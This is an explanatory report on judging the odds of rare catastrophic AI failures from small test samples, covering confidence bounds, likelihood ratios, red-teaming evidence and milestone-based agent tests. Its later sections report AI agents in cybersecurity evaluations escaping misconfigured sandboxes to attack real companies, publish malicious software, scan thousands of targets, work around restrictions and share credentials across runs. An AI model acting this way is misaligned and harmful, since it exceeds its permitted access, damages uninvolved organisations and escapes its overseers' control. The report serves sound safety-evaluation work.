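# Deciding About Rare, Catastrophic AI Failures from Small Samples of Tests

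## The decision and the terms needed to describe it

Deciding whether to release an AI system means judging, from a limited number of tests, how often it will do serious harm once people use it. A developer can estimate how often common faults occur by running the system many times and counting them. Catastrophic failures are harder to estimate because a failure can be too rare to appear in a few hundred or a few thousand tests, yet happen often enough over millions of uses to make the release a mistake. The problem involves both statistics and how people choose, and ought to choose, when they don't know the odds.

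Suppose a developer must decide whether to release a new system after running it 500 times under test conditions without a catastrophe. If the system is released, each use will bring an average benefit of 150 units, and each catastrophe will cause a loss of 1,000,000 units. The unit could be a dollar or anything else that puts gains and losses on one scale.

### The break-even rate

The answer turns on one unknown number, the probability p that a single use ends in catastrophe. Averaged over many uses, one use brings in 150 units and costs p × 1,000,000 units, so

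expected net value per use = 150 − 1,000,000 × p

Release pays when this is above zero, which means when p is below 150 / 1,000,000 = 0.00015, or one catastrophe in about 6,667 uses. This is the break-even rate, the failure rate at which the expected loss from release equals its benefit. (The formula counts the benefit even on uses that end badly. Leaving it out there would change the break-even rate only in the eighth decimal place.)

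| True rate p | Expected catastrophes per million uses | Expected loss (units) | Benefit (units) | Net (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 10 | 10 million | 150 million | +140 million |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 100 million | 150 million | +50 million |
| 0.00015 | 150 | 150 million | 150 million | 0 |
| 0.0002 | 200 | 200 million | 150 million | −50 million |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 million | 150 million | −850 million |

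A true rate of 0.0001 is below break-even, so by this accounting the developer should release, and should then expect about 100 catastrophes in a million uses. If the uses are independent, the count will usually be between 80 and 120. Someone who finds 100 catastrophes unacceptable at any benefit either puts the loss from a catastrophe far above 1,000,000 units or rejects weighing harm to some people against benefit to others.

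Release has become a bad bet at a rate of 0.0002 catastrophes per use. That is one more catastrophe in every 10,000 uses than at a rate of 0.0001, and the developer has 500 test runs with which to tell the two rates apart.

A million uses is also not many for a widely used model. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a post from the AI developer Anthropic, contrasts evaluations on thousands of examples with a released model that might process billions of queries a day. At one billion a day, a model reaches a million uses in about a minute and a half.

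### How far to trust the example

These figures are invented, and they are round so that readers can check the arithmetic. The break-even rate depends only on the ratio of benefit to loss, so multiplying both by ten does not change it. But uncertainty about the loss alone can make the break-even rate very uncertain. If a developer can only estimate the loss from a catastrophe as between 100,000 and 10,000,000 units, the break-even rate is between 0.0015 and 0.000015. A range that wide is probably modest for a harm that has never happened.

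Some losses may not fit on such a scale. People do not agree on how much convenience would offset a death. The people harmed may not be the people who benefit. A single very large catastrophe might also end the product, or much else, so adding up a hundred of them would make no sense. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that setting thresholds for acceptable risk remains difficult, especially for risks with wide effects on society. The break-even rate is still useful in these cases, mainly because anyone who disagrees with a release then has to say which number or step of the reasoning they reject.

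The example also gives the developer only two options, release or no release, and sets the value of not releasing at zero. Real developers can test for longer or release to a small group first, and delay has its own downsides. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, accounts for delay by comparing how bad it is to release an unsafe model with how bad it is to delay unnecessarily. A regulator might, for example, treat the unsafe release as a hundred times worse. With this approach, nobody has to put a value on each use, but someone has to draw a line between "unsafe" and "acceptable" models and say how likely each was before the tests. The worked example instead lets the failure rate take any value.

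### Test runs, benchmarks and red-teaming

A test run is one trial of an AI system under set conditions, scored for whether a specified failure occurred. In the simplest case, a tester sends the model a prompt (a piece of text), the model returns an answer, and a grader decides whether the answer counts as a failure. The grader may be a short program, another AI model or a person.

Runs take longer when the system under test is an AI agent, which uses tools and acts over many steps with little supervision. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a support agent handling a refund for a frustrated customer. The agent has to check who the customer is, process the refund and close the ticket, while a second AI model often plays the customer. Anthropic calls the refund case a "task" and each attempt at it a "trial", which is the same thing as a test run. Testers repeat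 tasks because a model's output varies between runs, even on the same input. So "500 test runs" can mean 500 different tasks tried once each or 50 tasks tried ten times each, which provide quite different evidence.

Test results also depend on what the grader looks at. Anthropic separates the transcript, the record of everything the agent did and wrote, from the outcome, the state of the test environment at the end. An agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Tests for catastrophes need the same care, and they also need a stand-in for the catastrophe, because testers do not let the real one happen. For example, a tester might give the agent a copy of a company's computer system and count a failure whenever the agent issues a command that would have wiped the records. "No catastrophe in 500 runs" therefore means that the grader detected no instance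 of the chosen stand-in under the conditions the tester set up.

Developers get test runs in two main ways. The first is a benchmark, a standardised set of tasks that stays the same from system to system so that people can compare results. Bengio and colleagues add that its tasks are often meant to represent real-world use. The 500 runs in the worked example are a realistic size for a benchmark. The eight safety-related test suites that Kaur reviews hold between 250 and 2,100 prompts, and AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests, holds 520.

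In red-teaming, a group of people or an automated system acts as an adversary, looking for inputs that make an AI system misbehave. They might try "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to get around a model's safety restrictions. Red-teamers can adapt to the system they are testing and follow up whatever seems promising, so they may find failures that a fixed benchmark would miss. But finding no failures does not show that the risk is low.

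Kaur counts an entire adaptive search as one trial. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, each written in light of the previous answer, the prompts are not independent trials. A second trial would mean starting again with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. A developer who reports such a campaign as "100 runs without a failure" has inflated the sample a hundredfold. In the worked example, 500 runs means 500 separate trials.

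Sources define these terms differently. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), equates red-team testing with the testing of safeguards. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) uses a much broader working definition of red teaming as structured testing to find flaws in AI systems. It adds that the field has no consensus on the scope of red teaming or on how to judge it. Benchmarking is somewhat more settled, but *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the US standards institute NIST, describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as only beginning to emerge. Readers of a test result should therefore check what the testers did before relying on the label.

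### What a failure rate is a rate of

The failure rate is the probability p that one run, under stated conditions, produces the specified failure. Kaur argues that this rate depends on the model together with how testers try to bring the failure out, the rule for scoring it, the threat they have in mind and how they draw their samples, so it is not a fixed property of the model. For example, a grader who also flags borderline answers will report a higher rate for the same model.

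The worked example therefore involves at least two rates. The 500 runs give direct evidence about the rate under the developer's test conditions, but the developer must compare the rate in real use with 0.00015. The two rates could be close, or they could differ by a factor of a thousand in either direction, and the 500 runs alone cannot show which.

A failure rate measures a model's propensity, which is different from its capability. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science distinguishes capability evaluations, which measure how well a model performs certain tasks, from propensity evaluations, which measure how likely it is to behave in certain ways. The break-even calculation requires the propensity, because a model that is able to wipe a company's records may do so only once in a million runs.

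### Risk, ambiguity and experience

In AI safety, "risk" usually means the combination of a harm's probability and severity, as Bengio and colleagues define it, but in decision theory it means a situation in which the decision-maker knows the probabilities. From here on, "risk" has the decision-theoretic meaning when it is contrasted with "ambiguity".

The standard illustration of risk and ambiguity uses an urn. A player bets on the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn that she knows holds 50 red and 50 black balls. She faces risk, because the outcome is uncertain but she knows the odds. If she knows only that the urn holds 100 red and black balls, and not how many of each, she faces ambiguity. She still knows which outcomes are possible, but not their probabilities. *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (2026) applies the term "ambiguity"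 wherever probabilities are only partially specified, so a player who knows something about the mix can still face ambiguity.

Suppose finally that she doesn't know the mix but, before she bets, may draw a ball, look at it and put it back as often as she likes. She then makes a decision from experience, a choice based on sampled outcomes without stated probabilities. In a decision from description, someone tells her the outcomes and their probabilities beforehand. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) combines choices under risk, under ambiguity and from experience in a single task. These kinds of choice differ in the information the chooser has.

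In the laboratory, the urn is usually a computer screen with two buttons, each of which stands for a lottery with unknown payoffs. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* calls this a "computerized money machine". In one version, the player clicks as often as she wants for free and then makes a single choice that counts, roughly like a developer who tests a system before release. In another, every click pays out, which is closer to the situation of someone who uses an AI system day after day. *Centaur* (2024), a paper on a computer model of human cognition, reproduces the instructions and a sample of play from the free-clicking version. The player draws 4 points four times in a row, then 0, then 4 three more times. If she had stopped after four draws, she would have seen no sign that the lottery could pay nothing.

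*The description–experience gap* points out that few real-life situations come with complete and explicit information about outcomes and their probabilities, so pure risk is rare. A release decision instead combines ambiguity and experience. It involves ambiguity because the developer can describe the catastrophe and, in the example, put a loss on it, but cannot state its probability. The developer also has experience, having sampled the system 500 times and observed the results.

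Sampling can turn ambiguity into something close to risk. After a hundred thousand draws from the urn, the player knows the mix almost exactly. Rarer outcomes take more draws, and for a failure that might occur once in 10,000 runs, 500 runs remove little of the ambiguity. A developer who has sampled but still faces unknown odds may be pulled in opposite directions. People who have sampled often choose as if a rare outcome were less likely than it is (underweighting), which favours release, while a dislike of unknown odds favours holding back. The people in charge may also be in different situations. An engineer who watched the runs has sampled, whereas a board member who reads "0 failures in 500 runs" has a description of someone else's sample.

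### From tests to a decision

The developer first has to work out which failure rates are consistent with 500 clean runs. It then has to ask whether the test results carry over to real use, and whether it can estimate rates too small to observe directly. People then judge the evidence, and their choice depends on how they weigh rare outcomes they have sampled, what they believed before the tests and their attitude to unknown probabilities. Users who hand work to AI agents face a version of the same choice, as do AI models that make decisions themselves. Finally, an organisation has to use all of this to decide whether to release the system, restrict it or wait.

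## What a set of tests without a failure can show

If one test run fails with probability p, it comes out clean with probability 1 − p. Two independent runs both come out clean with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and a set of n runs contains no failure with probability

P(zero failures in n runs) = (1 − p)^n

A system that fails once in ten runs gets through one run 90% of the time and through twenty runs only 12% of the time. Lower failure rates take far longer to show. For the 500 runs of the worked example, the formula gives these figures:

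| True rate p | Expected failures in 500 runs | Chance of a zero-failure result | Does release pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.7% | No |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 61% | No |
| 0.0002 | 0.1 | 90% | No |
| 0.00015 | 0.075 | 93% | Break-even |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 95% | Yes |
| 0.00001 | 0.005 | 99.5% | Yes |

Five hundred clean runs are strong evidence against a failure rate of 0.01, because a system with that rate would fail about five times on average. They provide very little evidence about rates near break-even. The developer should release a system with a rate of 0.0001 and hold back one with a rate of 0.0002, but the first would pass all 500 runs 95% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Even at 0.001, far above break-even, a system is more likely than not to pass.

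The formula assumes that the runs are independent and have the same p. Sets of similar prompts violate that assumption, so a set without a failure is usually weaker evidence than the same number of independent runs without a failure.

### The upper bound and the rule of three

To get an upper confidence bound, statisticians use the formula in reverse. They pick a small probability, usually 5%, and ask how high the failure rate could be before a clean result became less likely than that. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

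95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 500, the bound is 0.00597, or about one failure in 167 runs. If the true failure rate were higher, the developer would see at least one failure in 500 runs more than 95% of the time.

The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the equation becomes n × p ≈ 3. The rule slightly overstates the bound, giving 30% after 10 runs without a failure when the exact figure is 26%, but at 500 runs the difference no longer matters. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set the rule out for doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, and Kaur credits them with the mathematics behind the newer work on AI tests.

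The bound is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934 and also covers results that include failures. To calculate the interval, the tester first chooses a small probability. The upper end is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer equals that probability, and the lower end is the rate at which the chance of seeing that number or more equals it. If there are no failures, the lower end is zero no matter how many runs the tester makes.

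In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) apply the interval to repeated answers from one model to one prompt. At a temperature of 0.7 (temperature sets how random the model's answers are), they drew no harmful answers and got a lower bound of zero. At 1.0 they drew four, and the bounds jumped when harmful answers appeared. In the worked example, if the 500th run had been the first to fail, the upper bound would have been 0.95% instead of 0.6%.

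Published bounds can be one-sided or two-sided, which matters when comparing them. Nazeri and colleagues split the permitted error equally between the two ends of the interval, which gives an upper bound of 0.74% for 500 clean runs at 95% confidence. The 0.6% figure puts all of the error at the upper end, which suits a developer who is only worried that the failure rate is too high.

### Getting down to the break-even rate

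The bound of 0.6% is about forty times the break-even rate of 0.00015. The failure rate could still be anywhere from zero, at which a million uses gain 150 million units, to 0.6%, at which they lose about 5.8 billion. To lower the bound to the break-even rate, the developer needs 3 / 0.00015 = 20,000 runs without a failure (19,971 by the exact formula), or about 30,700 for 99% confidence.

The system also has to be much better than break-even to have a good chance of passing such a test. A system with a true failure rate of 0.0001 would get through 20,000 runs without a failure only 14% of the time, even though it would be worth releasing. A system with a true failure rate of 0.00001 would pass 82% of the time.

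Suppose the developer planned to stop after 20,000 clean runs but sees one failure and considers extending the test. One failure in about 31,600 runs gives the same 95% upper bound, 0.00015, as no failures in 20,000. But extending the test only because of the failure gives the system two chances to pass. A system exactly at break-even would pass this two-stage test about 7.6% of the time, more than the 5% the developer would be claiming. The developer can avoid this problem by fixing the number of runs and the number of permitted failures in advance. If the developer repairs the fault, the repaired system is strictly a new one, and its count of runs starts again from zero.

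Software engineers faced this obstacle long before language models existed. In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that testing could not confirm the failure rates required of the most critical software, such as one failure in a billion hours for aircraft controls. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years. They also showed that if a system has run for some time without failing, someone with no other information should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without a failure. By that reasoning, after 500 tests without a failure, there is only about an even chance that the next 500 uses will also be free of failures, and a released system might face a million uses.

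### What the 95% refers to

According to Nazeri and colleagues, the method that gives a 95% upper bound of 0.6% produces an interval that contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. This guarantee is about how often the method works over many sets of tests, and the developer has only one set. The bound therefore does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.6%. Nor does it mean that the system has a 95% chance of being safe, because in the worked example even a rate just under 0.6% would be ruinous.

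Suppose 1,000 developers each test a different system 500 times. 900 of the systems are bad, with a failure rate of 0.001, and would lose money if released. The other 100 are good, with a rate of 0.00001. About 546 of the bad systems and nearly all of the good ones pass without a failure. The developer of each system that passes can report a 95% upper bound of 0.6%, and the true rate is below that bound every time. Yet about 85% of the systems that passed would lose money if released. If instead 900 systems were good and 100 bad, only about 6% of those that passed would lose money. A developer whose system passes has the same test result and the same bound in both cases, but the share of good systems among those tested is different. Developers have to get that share from evidence other than the 500 runs.

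The bound also isn't an estimate of the failure rate, since a system that could never fail would get the same 0.6% after 500 runs. It is still more useful than saying only that no failures occurred, and Kaur points out that reporting it takes the developer no extra effort. Readers can also calculate it themselves from the number of failures and the number of trials. But in a preliminary review of nine public reports on leading models, Kaur found only one result that came with both exact numbers.

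### Comparing a dangerous rate with an acceptable one

A different approach is to name two failure rates, one dangerous and one acceptable, and ask how far the tests favour one over the other. The likelihood ratio measures this. For a zero-failure result it is

likelihood ratio = [(1 − dangerous rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]^n

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence. A ratio of 0.1 means the result cuts the odds that the system is dangerous to a tenth of what they were. Kaur builds an account of AI safety tests on this formula in a preprint, posted before peer review, from APIsec Research Labs, a company's research group. Kaur does not claim the mathematics is new, and readers can check it with a calculator.

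If the dangerous rate in the worked example is 0.0002 and the acceptable one is 0.0001, the likelihood ratio after 500 clean runs is 0.95. A developer who had thought the two rates equally likely should lower their estimate of the chance of the dangerous one from 50% to just under 49%.

The developer would have learned much more from a single failure. The probability of exactly one failure in n runs is n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1), so the ratio for one failure is the dangerous rate divided by the acceptable rate, multiplied by the bracket above to the power n − 1. Here it is 1.90, which would raise the chance of the dangerous rate from 50% to about 66%.

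The next table gives both ratios for 500 runs when the dangerous rate is twice the acceptable one.

| Dangerous rate | Acceptable rate | Likelihood ratio, no failures | Likelihood ratio, one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.78 | 1.56 |
| 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.95 | 1.90 |

At low rates the failure moves the odds further than the clean result does, and at high rates it is the other way round. Kaur calculates where the two are equal. If r is the acceptable rate divided by the dangerous one, the crossing falls at a dangerous rate of about

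ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)]

With r = 0.5 and 500 runs, the crossing rate is 0.0014, about nine times the break-even rate. It falls in proportion as the number of runs grows, to about 0.000007 at 100,000 runs.

Kaur uses this to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks. On a benchmark of 520 prompts with a dangerous rate of 0.01, a clean result (no failures) is stronger evidence than one failure. This is correct, but at that rate both results favour the acceptable hypothesis. A system that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 runs, so one failure is fewer than expected. With 500 runs, a single failure favours the dangerous hypothesis only when the dangerous rate is below about 0.0028. A clean result is therefore stronger evidence than an opposing failure only when the dangerous rate is between 0.0014 and 0.0028. Failure rates that matter for catastrophes will usually be far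 lower.

A failure that testers can reproduce also settles whether the system can fail in this way, which no number of clean runs can do.

### How many runs each claim needs

The same formulas give the number of clean runs a developer needs before making a particular claim. Kaur tabulates these numbers for four dangerous rates, setting the acceptable rate at half the dangerous one. Recalculating every entry gives the same values.

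| What the clean runs achieve | Rate 0.01 | Rate 0.001 | Rate 0.0001 | Rate 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the system is dangerous | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Hold the chance that a dangerous system passes below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

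If the failure rate is ten times lower, a developer needs about ten times as many clean runs to cut the odds by the same factor. For a harm that occurs in 1% of runs, the 500 runs in the worked example are enough to cut the odds to a tenth. For a harm that occurs in 0.01% of runs, 500 runs are far too few even to halve the odds, and so are the 2,100 prompts in the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviews. The developer would need about 6,900 clean runs to halve the odds that the rate is 0.02% rather than 0.01%, and about 23,000 to cut them to a tenth. Which reduction is enough depends partly on how much the developer stands to lose.

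Kaur treats 100,000 independent trials as the most that a benchmark could feasibly include. Even that many trials without a failure cannot halve the odds that a system is dangerous if the failure rate that counts as dangerous is below about 0.000014. Kaur concludes that developers should then look for other kinds of evidence. The limit of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets. It may be too low for short, automatically graded prompts, but it seems more realistic for AI agents that work for hours on each run.

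Two other common claims need even larger samples. One is that a new version of a system is safer than the old one. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 0.01 to 0.005. With 520 runs of each, the chance is 23%. The same calculation for a drop from 0.0002 to 0.0001 gives about 185,000 runs of each.

The other claim is an estimate of the failure rate itself. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that plain sampling needs about 10 million runs to estimate a failure rate of 0.00001 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. This is why they and others look for methods that need fewer runs.

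### A review of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs

Few developers publish counts of rare, serious failures, but Anthropic did so after a review in July 2026. OpenAI had just disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models. Anthropic then searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar behaviour by its Claude models. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports that it searched 141,006 runs and found three incidents affecting three organisations. The incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also gives three organisations and more than 141,000 runs.

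In each incident, the model was working on a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which it had to break into a simulated machine and find a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In four runs of one exercise, the model attacked a real company whose domain name matched the fictional target's. In another exercise, the model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran during the hour or so it was online. In the third, the model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application.

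Dividing by 141,006 gives two different rates, shown here with two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals.

| Unit counted | Count | Rate per 100,000 runs | 95% interval per 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 3 | 2.1 | 0.4 to 6.2 |
| Runs | 6 | 4.3 | 1.6 to 9.3 |

The first row counts four attacks on one company as a single event, which may be closer to what an insurer or regulator wants to know. The second row is a failure rate in the sense used so far. The interval for runs is too narrow because it treats the six runs as independent, when four of them shared a model, an exercise and a mistaken target.

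If a tester had picked 500 of these runs at random, the chance of missing all six would have been about 98%. A tester who missed all six would have reported an upper bound of 0.6%, or 600 per 100,000, which is about 140 times the rate that the full review found. The tester would have had to read roughly 55,000 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the six.

The counts also depended on how thoroughly anyone searched. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed any of them before the July review. In September Anthropic reported that its first search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which brought the number of runs with an incident to seven. The missed transcripts also increase the total number of runs, so the revised rate is at most 7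 in 141,006, or 5.0 per 100,000.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other incident as severe. The original six failures and the one found later make seven runs in 481 million, or about 0.0015 per 100,000, some 3,000 times lower than the July figure. The wider search mostly added runs in which the model had no reason to attack anything. All four incidents came from exercises built by a single outside partner, so counting only that partner's exercises would raise the rate.

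The number of failures also depends on how the failure is defined. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases that it considered much less severe, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website or working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. These cases are not among the seven runs, which include only unauthorised access to real systems at the severity of the first reports.

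## When a test result carries over to real use

A developer can apply the 0.6% bound from 500 clean runs to real use only if the runs are independent, the test can bring out the failure, and real use resembles the test conditions. If any of these is false, the developer usually knows less than the bound suggests, and may know nothing about the failure rate in real use.

### Prompts from the same template

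Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template by changing a name or rewording a request. If a model refuses one version it will probably refuse the next, so the second refusal adds little. The intra-cluster correlation, r, measures how alike the results are within a family of similar prompts. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the whole family always passes or fails together. For families of m prompts, the standard correction is to divide the number of prompts by the design effect:

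design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Kaur gives the example of families of 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1 within each family. The design effect is 3.4, so the benchmark's effective sample size is only about 29% of its nominal size. If the 500 runs in the worked example came from 20 such families, they would count as about 147 independent runs.

The design effect corrects variances, and Kaur treats it as only a rough guide to results without failures. The better method is a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate differ between families. The next table gives the 95% upper bound by both methods for 500 runs without failures, 25 in each of 20 families.

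| Correlation r | Effective sample | Bound from the effective sample | Bound from the beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 147 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 38 | 7.5% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 20 | 13.9% | 13.9% |

At a correlation r of 0.1, the design effect raises the bound too much here, since the better model only doubles it. But the developer can't estimate r from a clean result, because 500 passes look the same whatever r is. The developer has to estimate it from milder failures that are common enough to count, and rare failures may cluster more tightly.

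### Prompts, responses and conversations

Testers also create families when they send the same prompt several times. Kaur's example comes from the model card in which Anthropic described Claude 2. Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts, and in four cases its response was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Counting each prompt once gives a rate of 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

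But Anthropic drew five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the model card does not report how many were harmful. It reports only that about half of the responses were affected in one of the four cases. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, there could have been from about 5 to 18 harmful responses, or 0.3% to 1.1% of the total.

Kaur argues that claims about real use should use the rate per response, because users receive responses rather than prompts. This is right for someone who asks once, but someone who wants a harmful answer can ask the same question five times, and the rate per prompt better describes their chances of getting one.

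If the 500 runs in the worked example were 100 independent prompts answered five times each, the developer could be sure of only 100 independent trials. The upper bound on the share of prompts that produce a failure within five responses would then be 3.0%. The failure rate per response can't exceed that share, so 3.0% is a safe upper bound for it too. The developer can claim the lower bound of 0.6% only if responses to the same prompt are no more alike than responses to different prompts.

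A third possible unit is the whole conversation. Business Standard reports that Anthropic recommended this unit in a November 2026 paper because a model may refuse a request at first and comply after several follow-up questions. Under Anthropic's approach, the model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point in the conversation. The failure rate per conversation will therefore tend to be higher than the rate per response, and the two are not comparable.

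### Whether the test would have found the failure

A clean result is weak evidence if a dangerous model would probably have passed too. Kaur therefore asks for two rates. One is the detection rate, which is how often the procedure brings out the failure in a model known to be capable of it. The other is how often the same procedure brings out the failure in an acceptable model. Putting them in place of the two failure rates in the earlier likelihood ratio gives

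likelihood ratio = [(1 − detection rate) / (1 − rate on acceptable models)]^n

where n is the number of independent trials that found nothing. Kaur's illustrative rates, which do not describe any real procedure, give these results:

| Procedure | Detection rate | Rate on acceptable models | Trials without a failure | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of 520 prompts | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 520 | 0.77 |
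| Expert campaign | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Expert campaign | 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 0.13 |
| Expert campaign | 0.9 | 0.9 | Any number | 1 |

A single red-teaming campaign that finds nothing can cut the odds that a model is dangerous to a ninth of their previous value, a reduction that would require about 4,400 clean prompts on the benchmark. The campaign can do this only if such campaigns rarely succeed against acceptable models. Skilled attackers who can break almost any model have a high success rate, but their failure to break a particular model is weak evidence about whether it is dangerous or acceptable. Kaur concludes that the attack success rate, a common way to report red-teaming, does not show how much a clean result should lower those odds.

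These rates describe whole campaigns, so n is the number of campaigns. No single prompt has a 90% chance of exposing a dangerous model. Entering the hundred prompts of one campaign as n = 100 would divide the odds by 9^100, which would imply more certainty than any test could provide.

To measure the detection rate, testers need a positive control, a reference model that they know can produce the failure. They run the same procedure on it and count how often the failure appears. According to Kaur, AI developers routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate. Testers also need to run a reasonable number of trials on the control. If ten out of ten campaigns produce the failure, the detection rate could still be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. With a detection rate of 74% instead of 90%, one campaign without a failure would cut the odds only to 0.29.

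Positive controls are less helpful for the worked example. A reference model that fails readily shows that the procedure can find a common failure, but the developer is worried about a model that fails once in 5,000 uses. A procedure that always catches the common failure could still nearly always miss the rare one. Measuring how the procedure performs on acceptable models is harder still, because the tester first has to know that a model is acceptable.

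### Many attempts at one harmful task

Some harmful tasks take an AI agent many steps, such as setting up its own infrastructure or acquiring resources. Agents rarely complete these tasks in tests, so testers divide each task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state just before each milestone, and see whether it gets past it. A clean result is one in which the agent never succeeds, because success here is the harm.

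The preprint *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what we can conclude from such a result if the agent can keep trying. The answer depends on what the agent loses when an attempt fails. Suppose the agent has to pass k milestones and makes B attempts, each of which is one try at one milestone with a small probability p of success.

Suppose the agent must pass k milestones and makes B attempts, each with probability p of success. If every failed attempt sends it back to the start, it has to pass all k milestones in a row, and its chance of finishing is roughly B × p^k. If it keeps its progress, it only needs k successes in total, and its chance is roughly (B × p)^k / k!, which grows much faster with the number of attempts.

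Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to results that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024. In one task, the agent tried each of four milestones ten times and failed every time. The goal was to show with 97.5% confidence that the risk of the agent completing the task was at most 1%.

If the agent's success probability is the same at every milestone, the highest value consistent with the 40 failed attempts is 8.8%, because an agent with that probability would fail 40 times in a row 2.5% of the time. Its chance of passing four milestones in a row is 0.088^4, or about 0.00006. A run of four could begin at B − 3 places in B attempts, so under full reset the risk is at most (B − 3) × 0.00006. This bound stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof raises the limit to 185.

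If the agent keeps its progress, it needs any four successes. The chance of getting them is 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11, so the same test results support only 10 attempts. An agent with these success rates would have a more than 99.9% chance of finishing the task by the 169th attempt.

The amount of testing needed also depends on whether progress carries over between attempts. To support a claim that the risk is at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts at four milestones, testers would need about 1,200 clean results if each attempt starts from scratch and about 16 million if progress is kept. Agents that can save files, notes or account details between attempts are probably closer to the second case.

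Both limits assume that, at every milestone, the agent's chance of success in real use never exceeds its chance in the tests, whatever has happened before. The tests don't check this, and it isn't enough for it to be true on average. Suppose that in one deployment out of a hundred the agent finds a password that makes every step succeed. Tests of two milestones, each from a fresh start, would show a 1% success rate at both. Multiplying these rates would give a risk of 1 in 10,000, but the real risk would be 1 in 100, because the same password makes both steps succeed.

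There is some evidence that the assumption fails in practice. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Højmark and colleagues that milestone-based estimates can understate how often agents complete the whole task. The model also leaves out agents that bypass a milestone.

### Rates from AISI's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times in July 2026, using seven models. Shivam reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that in 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

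AISI had given the agents live internet access so they could find their own tools. It had also switched off the models' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure raw capability.

Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) gives the count for the model with the most incidents. Subtracting that count from the totals leaves one run in 79 for the other six models.

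| Runs counted | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| The other six models | 1 of 79 | 1.3% |

The combined rate for all seven models depends on how many runs AISI gave each one, so it doesn't describe any particular model. The rate for Mythos 5 has a 95% interval from 10% to 36% if the runs were independent, but they may not have been. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes an agent that left account details in a public place so that agents in other runs could use them.

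None of these is the rate for a released product. Released models normally run with the classifiers on, which should lower the rate, but many users also give their agents internet access. The 122 runs cannot show how much each condition contributed.

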